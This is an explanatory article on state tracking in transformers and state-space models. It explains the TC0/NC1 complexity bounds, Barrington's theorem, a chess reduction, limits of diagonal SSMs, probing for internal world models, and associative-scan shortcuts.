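# State-tracking limits and the internal world models of fixed-depth networks

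## What does it mean for a network to track the state of a world?

State tracking means working out the current condition of a world from its starting condition and the sequence of changes since then. The shell game is a simple example. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, then those in positions 4 and 2, and asks where the ball is. The first swap moves the ball to position 3, the second moves it to position 5, and the third doesn't move it, so it ends in position 5. If the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order, the ball would be in position 3.

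A neural network that receives the swaps as text has to compute the answer. Transformers and state-space models, the two main families of language model, pass an input of any length through the same number of layers. Complexity theorists have shown that, if a standard conjecture holds, such networks cannot follow every changing world over arbitrarily long sequences. Yet interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have recovered board positions with nearly perfect accuracy from networks trained only on lists of game moves. And according to several theorems about control systems and agents, anything that acts successfully in an environment must contain a model of it. These results look hard to reconcile, partly because words like "state", "depth" and "model" mean different things in different literatures.

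### States, updates and word problems

The *state* of a world is whatever in its present condition determines how it will respond to further events. In the shell game it is the arrangement of the cups, or only the ball's position if nobody will ask about anything else. (An observer who sees just part of the world has to make do with a probability distribution over possible states, a *belief state*.) An *update* is an event that can change the state. If s_t is the state after t updates and x_t is the update at step t, the world follows the recursion

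s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t),

where f is the rule of change. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, start from this formula, and a classical recurrent neural network carries it out quite literally, with one application of a learned f per step. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, add two conditions to the definition: the states and the updates each form a finite set, and the composition of updates is associative. Associativity means that grouping makes no difference. Someone can merge the second and third swaps into one rearrangement before looking at the first, as long as the order stays the same.

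The mathematical version of the task describes only the updates, not the cups. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, treat each update as an element of a *monoid*, which is a set with an associative way of combining two elements into a third and one element that does nothing. A *group* is a monoid in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The *word problem* of a monoid is to find the single element that a sequence of elements combines into. Applying that element to the starting state gives the current state.

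A light switch is an easy example. Its monoid has two elements, 1 for a flip and 0 for leaving the switch alone, which combine by addition modulo 2. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 adds up to 0, so the light ends as it began. The order of the actions doesn't matter, so counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd is enough to tell whether the light has changed.

Swaps of five cups generate S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Counting the swaps does not help track the ball, because the same swaps in a different order can put it somewhere else. Order-dependence alone does not make a group hard. Some order-dependent groups are solvable, meaning that they break down into layers of groups in which order does not matter, but S5 is not one of them. Following a single ball and ignoring the other cups is no easier, since five such trackers run in parallel, one for each starting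 position, would together give the whole arrangement. Merrill and colleagues therefore work with a yes-or-no version of the S5 problem, which is to decide whether the first object has returned to first place.

Updates to variables in a computer program vary in difficulty in the same way. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts these updates by the kind of assignment they make. Setting a constant once and overwriting a variable with a fresh value are easy to track, because the current value depends on one earlier write. Adding a number to a variable resembles the light switch when the variable has a finite range and wraps around. Exchanging the values of two variables is the same as the cup swap.

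### How transformers and state-space models process a sequence

A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, part of a word, or here a swap) into a vector and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention step and a feedforward step. In the attention step, position i computes a query vector q_i and compares it with a key vector k_j at each position j up to and including its own. A normalisation called softmax converts the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted sum of the value vectors v_j at those positions:

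output_i = Σ_{j≤i} softmax_j(q_i · k_j) v_j.

The feedforward step then transforms each position's vector separately.

Attention thus gives every position access to the whole input so far, in every layer, but it cannot send a result back to a lower layer. Each layer works on what the layer below produced, so if the network computes s_{t−1} in layer 6, it can compute s_t from s_{t−1} in layer 7 at the earliest. Mozer and colleagues describe the state as moving up through the layers with each new input until it reaches the top. A transformer with 32 layers that used one layer for each swap would run out of layers after 32 swaps. A network does not always need a separate layer for each update, however, since one attention step can gather all the flips of a light switch at once. Much of the dispute about what these networks can track is about which other worlds allow such shortcuts.

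A state-space model (SSM) has a sideways path as well. Each of its layers carries a hidden vector h along the sequence and updates it at every position:

h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i.

Here x_i is the layer's input at position i. The *transition matrix* A_i determines what becomes of the old contents of h, and B_i determines what the new input adds. The formula looks like the recursion for the world itself, which is how these models came by their reputation for tracking state. But the update is linear. Between one position and the next the model multiplies and adds, and it applies no other function to h. Merrill and colleagues therefore write out the recursion as a single sum,

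h_i = Σ_{j≤i} (A_i A_{i−1} ⋯ A_{j+1}) B_j x_j,

which a computer can evaluate for all positions in parallel. A classical recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, and that blocks the rearrangement.

How much the sideways path can carry depends on the transition matrix. A hidden vector with one entry can track the light switch if the matrix can be negative. The network multiplies the entry by −1 at each flip and by 1 otherwise, so the entry's sign gives the state. Tracking cup swaps requires moving the contents of one entry into another, so the matrix must have non-zero entries off the diagonal and must be different for each swap. Neither of the two best-known SSMs meets both requirements. S4 multiplies by the same matrix whatever the input is. Mamba varies its matrix with the input but keeps it diagonal, so a single update can only rescale each entry.

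### Fixed depth and external memory

Transformers and SSMs both have *fixed depth*. Their designers choose the number of layers in advance, and it stays the same whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer input requires more computation because each layer has more positions to process, but it doesn't add layers. Gu and colleagues argued in 2021 that linear SSMs can simulate recurrent networks in general, but Merrill and colleagues point out that the argument assumes an unlimited number of layers.

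*External memory* is anything the network writes and later reads back, such as a file or the output of a tool. The input window, the text the network can take in at once, does not count. In the shell game, the window holds the list of swaps, which the network did not write and cannot revise, and the list does not include the ball's current position. A transformer also stores intermediate vectors from earlier positions in the input, but these are internal. They do not get around the depth limit, because a layer can use only the stored vectors from the layer below.

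Chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before its answer, counts as external memory. Once a model has written that the ball is now in position 3, those words become input to the bottom layer, and the model can use all its layers again to continue from that position.

### Four meanings of "world model"

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models of system dynamics among the things called "world models", and uses a definition broad enough to cover an environment's structure, state or dynamics. For a network that processes a history of updates, the term can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

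The most modest claim is that someone can read the state from the network's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this precise. In the shell game, the table with its cups produces the input, a list of swaps, and the lower part of the network turns that input into activations. Researchers then use examples to fit a *probe*, a simple and usually linear function that maps the activations to the ball's position. If the probe's output matches the true position, the activations contain a model of the state. Li and colleagues add two conditions to rule out trivial successes. An equally simple function of the raw input must fail, since otherwise the data contained the state from the start. The state must also not be easy to recover from the network's output, because a network trained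 to output the ball's position will represent it just beforehand. They also do not infer a model from good performance alone, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game.

A probe may be able to read a state from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that state. Li and colleagues imagine activations with two parts, where one part contains the state and later layers use only the other. To show that the network uses the state, a researcher has to change the activations so that the probe's output changes from position 3 to position 5, then check that the network's answer changes to match. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked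 the sentiment of the text. The network produced negative reviews when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive reviews when they held it at one.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also tests for state tracking, but by comparing how a network continues different histories rather than by examining its activations. In a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and for any two different states, some continuation must be allowed from only one of them. Swapping cups 1 and 2 twice leaves the table as it was, so a network should continue that history as it would an empty one. Checking only whether the next move is legal is a poor substitute for this test, as the paper shows with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven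 columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random, and so contains no information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

A network might also contain the rules of change, the function f itself. It could then work out what a swap would do to any arrangement, including one that has not occurred. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, usually mean this by a model, because planning requires it. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) likewise defines a world model as a set of states together with a map from inputs to states. For fixed-depth networks, it is important to distinguish having f from being able to apply it many times in succession. A network might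 contain a perfect rule for a single swap and still lose track of the ball at the fiftieth because it has too few layers.

A *faithful model* is an internal model from which the right state can be read for every legal history, including unfamiliar ones, and which the network uses for its outputs in every case. When two histories lead to the same state, a network with such a model works from that state in both cases. The model also respects the rules of change in a limited sense, because it remains right when any history is extended by one update, whether or not the network could simulate a hypothetical move. Covering every history is a demanding standard. Five cups allow ten different swaps, so there are 10^20 histories of twenty swaps, far more than any training set could contain, and games can be longer than that. Actual networks will meet the standard only approximately. Li and colleagues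 accept that the same is true of their own equations, and they interpret an approximate match as evidence for a model that explains part of a network's behaviour, while rules of thumb may explain the rest.

### Two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1

Theorists study what fixed-depth networks cannot compute by comparing them with Boolean circuits, which pass bits through simple gates. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines a circuit's *size* as its number of gates and its *depth* as the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for all lengths takes a family of circuits. The important question is how fast their size and depth grow with input length.

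TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 when at least k of them are 1. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) uses majority gates instead, which define the same class, and also requires that a program with very little working memory can generate the circuit for each input length.

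Tracking the light switch is in TC0. For four updates, a circuit can use four gates that output 1 when there are at least one, two, three and four flips, respectively, with the outputs of the second and fourth inverted. Two of the resulting bits are 1 if the number of flips is even, and three are 1 if it is odd. A final gate with threshold 3 therefore outputs 1 only when the number is odd. Longer sequences need wider rows of gates, but not more rows.

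NC1 allows only gates with two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The cup problem is in NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, turning each pair into one rearrangement, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps, and every round has the same small depth because there are only 120 possible rearrangements.

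Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, since circuits of logarithmic depth can count. Whether NC1 is larger depends on whether threshold circuits of constant depth can solve the S5 word problem, which is to compose a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC1 can be translated into this one, a result that Merrill and colleagues use in *Olmo Hybrid*. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve the S5 word problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

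Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has shown unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. Lower bounds are also weak for circuits with no depth limit. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a claimed proof that checking a list for duplicates takes slightly more than linearly many gates, but specialists have yet to verify it, and it would not separate TC0 from NC1. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November 2026, still has to assume that the classes differ. The argument that transformers, S4 and Mamba cannot follow the cups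 indefinitely needs the same assumption, because it places all three in TC0, and following the cups lies outside TC0 only if the classes differ.

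## Which worlds can a network of fixed depth not track?

The argument that transformers, S4 and Mamba cannot follow the cups indefinitely relies on Barrington's theorem about NC1 and on a construction that turns each of these networks into a constant-depth threshold circuit.

### From a transformer to a threshold circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that threshold circuits can simulate transformers. The proof assumes *logarithmic precision*: on an input of n tokens, each vector inside the network takes at most c log n bits, for some constant c. (For a million tokens, log2 n is about 20.) A vector of that size can hold its own position in the sequence and point to a few others, but it can't hold the whole input. The assumption matters because earlier researchers had shown that transformers with infinite precision can compute anything a computer can.

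The construction replaces each part of the network with gates. A function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can compute it with a lookup table, using one gate to recognise each input and further gates to read off the answer. The table for any such function has depth 3 and polynomial size. Lookup tables can compute the initial embedding, the attention score between two positions and the feedforward step, because each of these depends on a fixed number of short vectors. The attention sum has n terms, so a lookup table for it would be exponentially large, but threshold gates can add n short numbers in a constant depth, which Merrill and Sabharwal write as d_⊕.

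Each layer needs two such sums, one for the softmax normalisation and one for the weighted values, and three rounds of lookup. With another lookup for the embedding, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2d_⊕)d.

The length n does not appear in the formula. Longer inputs make the circuit wider, but no deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a single program with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for every input length n. Without that condition, a family of circuits could have a different answer wired in for each length, and some such families solve problems that no algorithm can solve. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthens the condition from logarithmic memory to logarithmic running time. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether transformers can do everything in TC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of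 Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that they can if the input comes with polynomially many pause tokens, which are filler symbols that carry no information but give the network more positions to compute in.

### Barrington's theorem

The other half of the proof is older than transformers. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, studied a machine whose memory has only five possible states. It works through a fixed list of instructions, each of which reads one input bit and uses it to choose between two updates to the memory. Barrington proved that with polynomially many instructions, such a machine can solve exactly the problems in NC1, which refuted a conjecture by Borodin and colleagues. One of these problems is telling whether most of the input bits are 1, even though that seems to require a count and five states cannot hold one.

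The proof turns logic into cup shuffling. A sequence of rearrangements can represent a bit by leaving the five cups alone when the bit is 0 and moving them around a certain five-way cycle when it is 1. Take two cycles:

γ: 1→2→3→4→5→1
δ: 1→3→5→4→2→1

The sequence for "A and B" consists of the sequence for A with γ as its cycle, then the one for B with δ, then the one for A with γ reversed, and finally the one for B with δ reversed. If either A or B is 0, its two sequences have no effect and the other two cancel out. If both are 1, the cups go through γ, δ, the reverse of γ and the reverse of δ, which together produce another five-way cycle, 1→3→2→5→4→1. Relabelling the positions turns any five-way cycle into any other, so the result can serve as an input to the next gate. Negating a bit takes only one extra rearrangement.

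Each layer of gates makes the sequence at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a sequence of roughly 4^d rearrangements. In NC1 the depth is proportional to log n, so the sequence has polynomial length. Anyone who can work out where a long series of shuffles leaves five cups can therefore evaluate any circuit in NC1.

The construction depends on the sequence "γ, δ, undo γ, undo δ", called a *commutator*. When order makes no difference, as with the light switch, every commutator does nothing, so the sequence for "A and B" does nothing even when both bits are 1. In a *solvable* group, some commutators can have an effect, but if you keep taking commutators of commutators, everything cancels after a fixed number of rounds. The construction can therefore only handle circuits up to a fixed depth.

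The smallest solvable group in which order matters is S3, the group of rearrangements of three cups. Its six elements are three swaps, two rotations that move every cup one place left or right, and the identity, which moves nothing. Every commutator in S3 is a rotation or the identity, and these all commute with one another, so the second round of commutators gives only the identity.

Tracking three cups therefore takes only two rounds of counting. Every rearrangement can be built from swaps of the first two cups and rotations of all three, so we need to consider only these moves. The first round finds whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd at each step. The second adds up the rotations modulo 3, counting a rotation to the right as +1 after an even number of swaps and −1 after an odd number. This total and the final parity determine the arrangement. For example, suppose cups A,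 B and C rotate one place to the right, the first two swap, and all three rotate to the right again. The order changes from ABC to CAB, then ACB, then BAC. The two rotations count as +1 and −1 and cancel, leaving a single swap of the first two cups. A threshold circuit can do each round of counting for all positions at once, however long the sequence is.

With five cups there is no such decomposition. The obstacle is A5, the group of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. S5 divides into even and odd rearrangements, but A5 does not break down any further, and order matters inside it. *The Transformation Logics* (2023) gives the general form of Barrington's theorem, which is that the word problem of any fixed non-solvable group is complete for NC1 under AC0 reductions. *Complete* means that the problem is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 translates into it. An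 *AC0 reduction* is a translation that needs only constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. These circuits are weaker than threshold circuits.

If a log-precision transformer solved the S5 word problem at every length, applying Barrington's translation and then the transformer's threshold circuits would solve every problem in NC1 at constant depth. No such transformer exists unless TC0 and NC1 are equal.

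A small world can be this hard. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes one with five states, 0 to 4, and two kinds of event. The first moves each state to the next, with state 4 returning to 0. The second cycles states 0 to 3 in the same way and leaves state 4 unchanged. Applying the second event and then undoing the first exchanges states 3 and 4, and combining this exchange with the first event generates all 120 rearrangements of the five states. Addition modulo 60 is easy, although it has twelve times as many states.

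### The same bound for state-space models

The circuits for transformers do not carry over directly to an SSM, because its hidden vector goes through n updates within a single layer. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues start from the unrolled sum, in which the transition matrices of all later steps multiply each input's contribution B_j x_j. A circuit can compute all the terms in parallel and add them with threshold gates, and the operations between layers are much the same as in a transformer. The remaining difficulty is computing the products A_i A_{i−1} ⋯ A_{j+1}, each of which may contain almost n matrices. An SSM is in TC0 if threshold circuits of constant depth can compute these products and the individual matrices.

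In S4 every matrix is the same, so the product is the power A^(i−j). Mereghetti and Palano showed in 2000 that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute powers of integer matrices of a fixed size. In Mamba the matrices differ from step to step but are diagonal, so the matrix product reduces to a separate product of ordinary numbers for each diagonal entry. Hesse showed in 2001 that the same kind of circuit can compute these products. Merrill and colleagues extend both results to log-precision numbers by scaling the numbers up to integers, multiplying, and scaling back. Their argument for diagonal matrices also works for matrices of the form W diag(a_i) W⁻¹ with a fixed W, because each W⁻¹ in the middle of the product cancels with the W next to it.

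In all these cases the matrices within a layer commute, so the order of the updates does not affect their product. This is not true of matrices in general. To follow a ball under five cups, h can have five entries, with a 1 at the ball's position and 0 elsewhere. Swapping cups 1 and 3 then means multiplying h by the identity matrix with its first and third rows exchanged, and multiplying such matrices composes the swaps. A circuit that could multiply arbitrary sequences of matrices could therefore solve the S5 word problem. If the conjecture holds, no threshold circuit of constant depth can do that, so the proof does not extend to SSMs whose matrices are unrestricted and vary with the input.

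These models do have more power. Merrill and colleagues define IDS4 ("input-dependent S4"), in which A_i is an affine function of the input x_i (a linear function plus a constant). A single layer of IDS4 can track any world with finitely many states, because it can use the matrix of each update directly. It needs a special symbol at the start of the sequence to set the initial state. Turning the SSM into a classical recurrent network also lets it track these worlds, but makes it hard to run in parallel. IDS4 can still run in parallel, although the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

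The proof for S4 and Mamba concerns the unrolled sum, which can differ from the step-by-step recursion because of rounding errors. Merrill and colleagues assume that the difference is negligible, as it must be for the two forms to be interchangeable in practice.

### Swapping pieces on a chessboard

Cups are an artificial example, but Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chessboard is just as hard. In their version of the task, a network receives a starting position and a list of moves, each given only as a source square and a target square, and must output the final position. If any move is illegal, the correct output is a special "null" state.

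They place a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. These five pieces are the cups. The following twelve moves exchange whatever stands on a8 and c8:

| Black moves | White replies |
|---|---|
| a8 to a7 | a1 to b1 |
| c8 to c6 | b1 to a1 |
| a7 to c7 | a1 to b1 |
| c6 to a6 | b1 to a1 |
| c7 to c8 | a1 to b1 |
| a6 to a8 | b1 to a1 |

The white piece moves only to fill White's turns and ends where it began. The black pieces leave the back rank, go around each other and return to each other's squares. They move only along ranks and files, as both rooks and queens can, so the sequence works whichever of the five pieces are on a8 and c8. Similar sequences swap the other pairs. Any rearrangement of the five pieces takes at most four swaps, and therefore at most 48 moves.

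Replacing each rearrangement with its list of moves turns an instance of the S5 word problem into a chess-tracking problem. If the rook is back on a8 in the final position, the first object has returned to first place. The translation handles each rearrangement separately, so it adds only constant depth. A constant-depth network that tracked every legal sequence of chess moves would therefore also solve the S5 problem. Chess tracking is also in NC1, because a board has finitely many positions, so the problem is NC1-complete.

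The starting position can arise in a real game, and the moves are legal except that repeated positions would normally lead to a draw. The notation matters more, because standard chess notation usually names the piece that moves, so a reader who sees a rook go to c7 learns where the rook is without having tracked it. Merrill and colleagues prove hardness only for source-target notation and say that standard notation may make tracking easier. They find that format also matters for stories about objects changing hands, since one published format is not NC1-complete but their own variant is.

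The hard sequences are also very different from ordinary games. A hundred rearrangements can take 4,800 moves, nearly all of which move the same five pieces around one side of the board. The reduction shows that a fixed-depth network must fail on some legal histories if the conjecture is true, but it gives no reason to expect failure in a typical game.

### Three groups of sixty elements

To test whether trained networks behave as the theory predicts, Merrill and colleagues compared three word problems. Z60 is addition modulo 60, where order does not matter. Each element of A4 × Z5 pairs one of the 12 even rearrangements of four objects with a number that is added modulo 5. Order matters in this group, but it is solvable. A5 is not solvable. Each group has 60 elements, so the three tasks had the same number of symbols and states and differed only in the rule for combining them.

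The networks had to output the running product at every position, which gave them more feedback than a single answer at the end would have. The training data always included all 3,600 sequences of two elements. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the fewest layers a model needed to get more than 90% of unseen sequences entirely right. A classical recurrent network and IDS4 needed only one layer for all three groups, at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as A5 sequences grew longer, as the theory predicts. On the two groups where order matters, the transformer never needed fewer layers than S4 and Mamba, and often needed more.

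Transformers, S4 and Mamba unexpectedly needed more layers for longer sequences again on A4 × Z5, which circuits in TC0 can solve at any length. Merrill and colleagues offer two explanations. Each architecture may cover only a part of TC0 that excludes A4 × Z5, or it may be able to express a constant-depth solution that training fails to find. Later work on SSMs has found evidence of both.

### What diagonal models can express and what they learn

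Mamba's transition matrix is more restricted than the TC0 proof requires. Its diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink or preserve the hidden vector's entries but never change their sign. That rules out the one-entry method for the light switch, and extra entries do not help. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, consider SSMs with non-negative diagonal matrices and a fixed number of bits. If such a model receives the same symbol repeatedly, its output must eventually stop changing, so it cannot track a light that someone flips at every step.

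These models can recognise patterns in the order of events, such as whether a door has stayed shut since the alarm last rang. S4's constant matrix can pass a signal around a ring of entries, one place per step, and so count positions modulo any chosen number. That would be enough to track a light that flips at every step, but not one whose flips and pauses alternate irregularly, at least for S4D, the diagonal version of S4. According to a 2024 proof by Sarrof and colleagues, S4D cannot track such a light over sequences of arbitrary length.

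*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) shows that a one-layer, complex-valued diagonal SSM with finite precision can track a group over sequences of every length if and only if the group's elements commute, meaning that their order does not matter. Each entry of the hidden vector is updated by a rule of the form h → λh + b, where λ may be complex and so can rotate the entry as well as rescale it. If λ makes the entry shrink or grow, or b makes it drift steadily in one direction, the model can do without that entry in the long run. The remaining entries rotate around a centre. If two updates rotate the same entry around different centres, some combination of them produces a net shift, and repeating that combination makes the entry grow without bound. A working model must therefore rotate each entry around a single centre, and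 rotations around the same centre commute.

A diagonal SSM with k layers can track a group if and only if the group breaks down into a chain of k steps, each contributing a group in which order does not matter. S3 takes two layers, matching the two-stage count in the example with three cups. The first layer records whether the number of swaps is even or odd by flipping a sign, and the second turns its entry by 120 degrees in a direction that depends on that sign. A5 does not break down at all, so no number of diagonal layers can track it. Unlike the TC0 argument, this proof does not rely on an unproved conjecture, but it applies only to diagonal SSMs with finite precision.

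In practice the models learned much less than the theorem allows. Shakerinava and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 elements, then measured the longest sequence, between 100 and 1,000 elements, on which accuracy stayed above 90%. Mamba did not reach length 100 on any group, including the light switch. A modified Mamba whose entries may be negative tracked the light switch for 1,000 elements. A single layer of AUSSM, an SSM that changes its hidden vector by pure rotation, tracked all six groups in which order does not matter, for between 200 and 1,000 elements. But none of the diagonal models learned S3 or A4, even with the two layers that suffice in theory for AUSSM. A one-layer classical recurrent network tracked both for up to 1,000 elements.

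When the researchers started an AUSSM close to a solution for S3 that they had worked out by hand, it learned the task and remained correct up to at least four times its training length. AUSSM can express the solution, but ordinary training did not reach it, so its difficulty with solvable groups is learning a solution. Mamba cannot express one that works for all lengths.

This also affects how to read the earlier results on Z60. Merrill and colleagues found that the depth needed grew only for the two groups where order matters, while Shakerinava and colleagues' Mamba failed on addition modulo 60. The earlier experiment trained and tested networks at the same length, and a network can pass such a test without a method that works for longer sequences. The results for recurrent networks also differed. In the later experiment they failed to extrapolate on A5, although their architecture allows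 it.

### Precision, typical inputs and length

The bound for transformers still rests on the conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that experiments could provide evidence about it. If a transformer trained on a problem thought to lie outside TC0 generalised perfectly to harder instances, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. It would not prove this, because an experiment can only test inputs up to some length.

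Real transformers store numbers with 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length, so their precision is constant rather than logarithmic, which makes them weaker on long inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also covers this case. With constant precision, one pass through a transformer falls within AC0, whose circuits cannot count. Such a transformer cannot track even the light switch. This limit does not depend on a conjecture, because complexity theorists have proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. On random sequences of flips, such a circuit does hardly better than chance, and its advantage shrinks almost exponentially with length. Theorists still tend to prefer logarithmic precision. Merrill and colleagues point out that a transformer with a fixed number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input, so the stricter model exaggerates the weakness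 of networks that handle inputs of realistic size.

The theorem is also limited to the worst case. By itself, it implies only that a given network gets at least one sequence wrong at infinitely many lengths. A network that failed on one sequence in a trillion would be consistent with the theorem and still track state extremely well. For the S5 and A5 word problems, though, a technique called *random self-reduction* shows that hard sequences cannot be so rare.

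Suppose someone wants the product y of a particular sequence g_1, …, g_n. They draw random group elements h_0, …, h_n and replace each g_i with

h_{i−1}⁻¹ g_i h_i.

In the product of the new sequence, every h_i except the first and last cancels with its inverse, which leaves h_0⁻¹ y h_n. Multiplying by h_0 on the left and h_n⁻¹ on the right gives y. The new sequence is uniformly random whatever the original was, so a network that is right on 99% of random sequences has a 99% chance of being right on this one. Taking a majority vote over many such sequences makes the chance of error as small as desired. These steps can all be done in constant depth, so a network that did well on average would yield a constant-depth circuit that does well on every sequence.

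He and colleagues show that a network with only a slight advantage over guessing would be enough. Its wrong answers are useful too, because after the disguise is undone the errors follow the same distribution for every original sequence. Over many disguises the answers form a shifted copy of a known table of frequencies, and the shift identifies y. In A5 only one shift fits, unless the table is flat, which would mean that the network was guessing. So on uniformly random A5 sequences no constant-depth threshold circuit can beat the 1-in-60 chance of a guess by more than a vanishing amount, a bound that goes back to a 2013 result by Miles and Viola. In S5 the limit is also 1 in 60, although a blind guess would be right only 1 time in 120, because the circuit can count the odd rearrangements to find out whether the result is even or odd, which leaves 60 candidates. These bounds need a slightly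 stronger form of the conjecture than usual, in which constant-depth circuits fail at all sufficiently large lengths rather than just at infinitely many.

The average-case result depends on how the sequences are distributed. If nearly all A5 sequences contain at most three non-identity elements, a threshold circuit can find them by counting and look up their product. The network's accuracy can then approach 100%, even though the task remains impossible in the worst case. Ordinary chess games and computer programs are not made of uniformly random rearrangements either, so the self-reduction does not extend the chess result to typical games.

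The theorem also does not give the length at which a particular network will fail. For any single length, some circuit solves the problem, even if that circuit is just an enormous table, and Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly do not rule out success on short inputs. A network whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length can solve the S5 problem by combining neighbours in pairs, the same method that shows the problem is in NC1. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to give the product without writing out intermediate steps, accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed. Models with more layers stayed accurate up to longer lengths.

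## How do fixed-depth networks get the state right on sequences of moderate length?

Under the TC0 limit, a fixed-depth network can still get the state right on every sequence up to some length, which depends on the network's method. A network that applies one swap per layer can handle only one more swap with each extra layer, while one that combines neighbouring swaps in pairs doubles the number it covers with each extra round of combining.

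### The associative scan

Computer scientists call this method an *associative scan*. For example, suppose five cups undergo eight swaps, in this order: 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 1 and 3. Five digits can describe any rearrangement by listing where the cups in positions 1 to 5 end up. The first swap is 32145 and the second is 12543. We can combine them by following each cup through both swaps. The first swap moves the cup in position 1 to position 3, and the second moves it to position 5, so the combined code starts with 5.

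| Round | Swaps covered | Rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 52143, 24315, 42351, 31245 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | 54213, 41253 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 35142 |

A ball that starts in position 1 therefore ends in position 3. Following it one swap at a time gives the same answer, with the ball in positions 3, 5, 5, 5, 4, 1, 1 and 3 after successive swaps. The scan needs seven compositions, the same number as combining the swaps in order, but it takes only three rounds because it can do several compositions at once.

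The second-round entry for swaps 5 to 8, 41253, gives a destination for a ball in each of the five positions. Finding where the ball ends up also requires the entry for swaps 1 to 4, which puts the ball in position 5.

For n updates, the scan takes log2 n rounds, rounded up to a whole number. Sixty updates, about the length of a game of Othello, take six rounds, since log2 60 is about 5.9. A hundred updates take seven rounds, which is enough for up to 128.

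A network that has to give the state after every update can run a scan ending at each position. If a_t is the update at position t, then after round l that position holds the product of the last 2^l updates:

h_{t,l} = a_{t−2^l+1} ⋯ a_t.

In round l, each position combines its own product from the previous round with the one stored 2^(l−1) positions earlier, which attention can fetch. Position 8 starts with swap 8, then holds the product of swaps 7–8, then 5–8, and finally 1–8. Position 3 is finished after two rounds because there are no swaps before swap 1 to add. In general, computing the state after t updates takes ⌈log2 t⌉ rounds.

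### Shortcuts to automata

The scan is an example of a *shortcut*, a term from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies finite automata, machines that move between finitely many states according to the symbols they read. A shortcut is a family of networks, one for each sequence length T, that computes the states exactly with a depth that grows more slowly than T. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually refers to a misleading pattern in the training data.

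The definition allows some solutions that are too large to be useful. For example, ten layers could process 100 swaps if each layer looked up the combined effect of ten swaps in a table, but if each swap could be any of ten, the table would need 10^10 entries. Liu and colleagues therefore focus on networks whose width grows at most polynomially with T.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to log T, where T is the sequence length. The proof uses a parallel scan in which the vectors inside the network represent functions from states to states. For an automaton with |Q| states, the attention width is proportional to |Q| and the feedforward width to |Q|².

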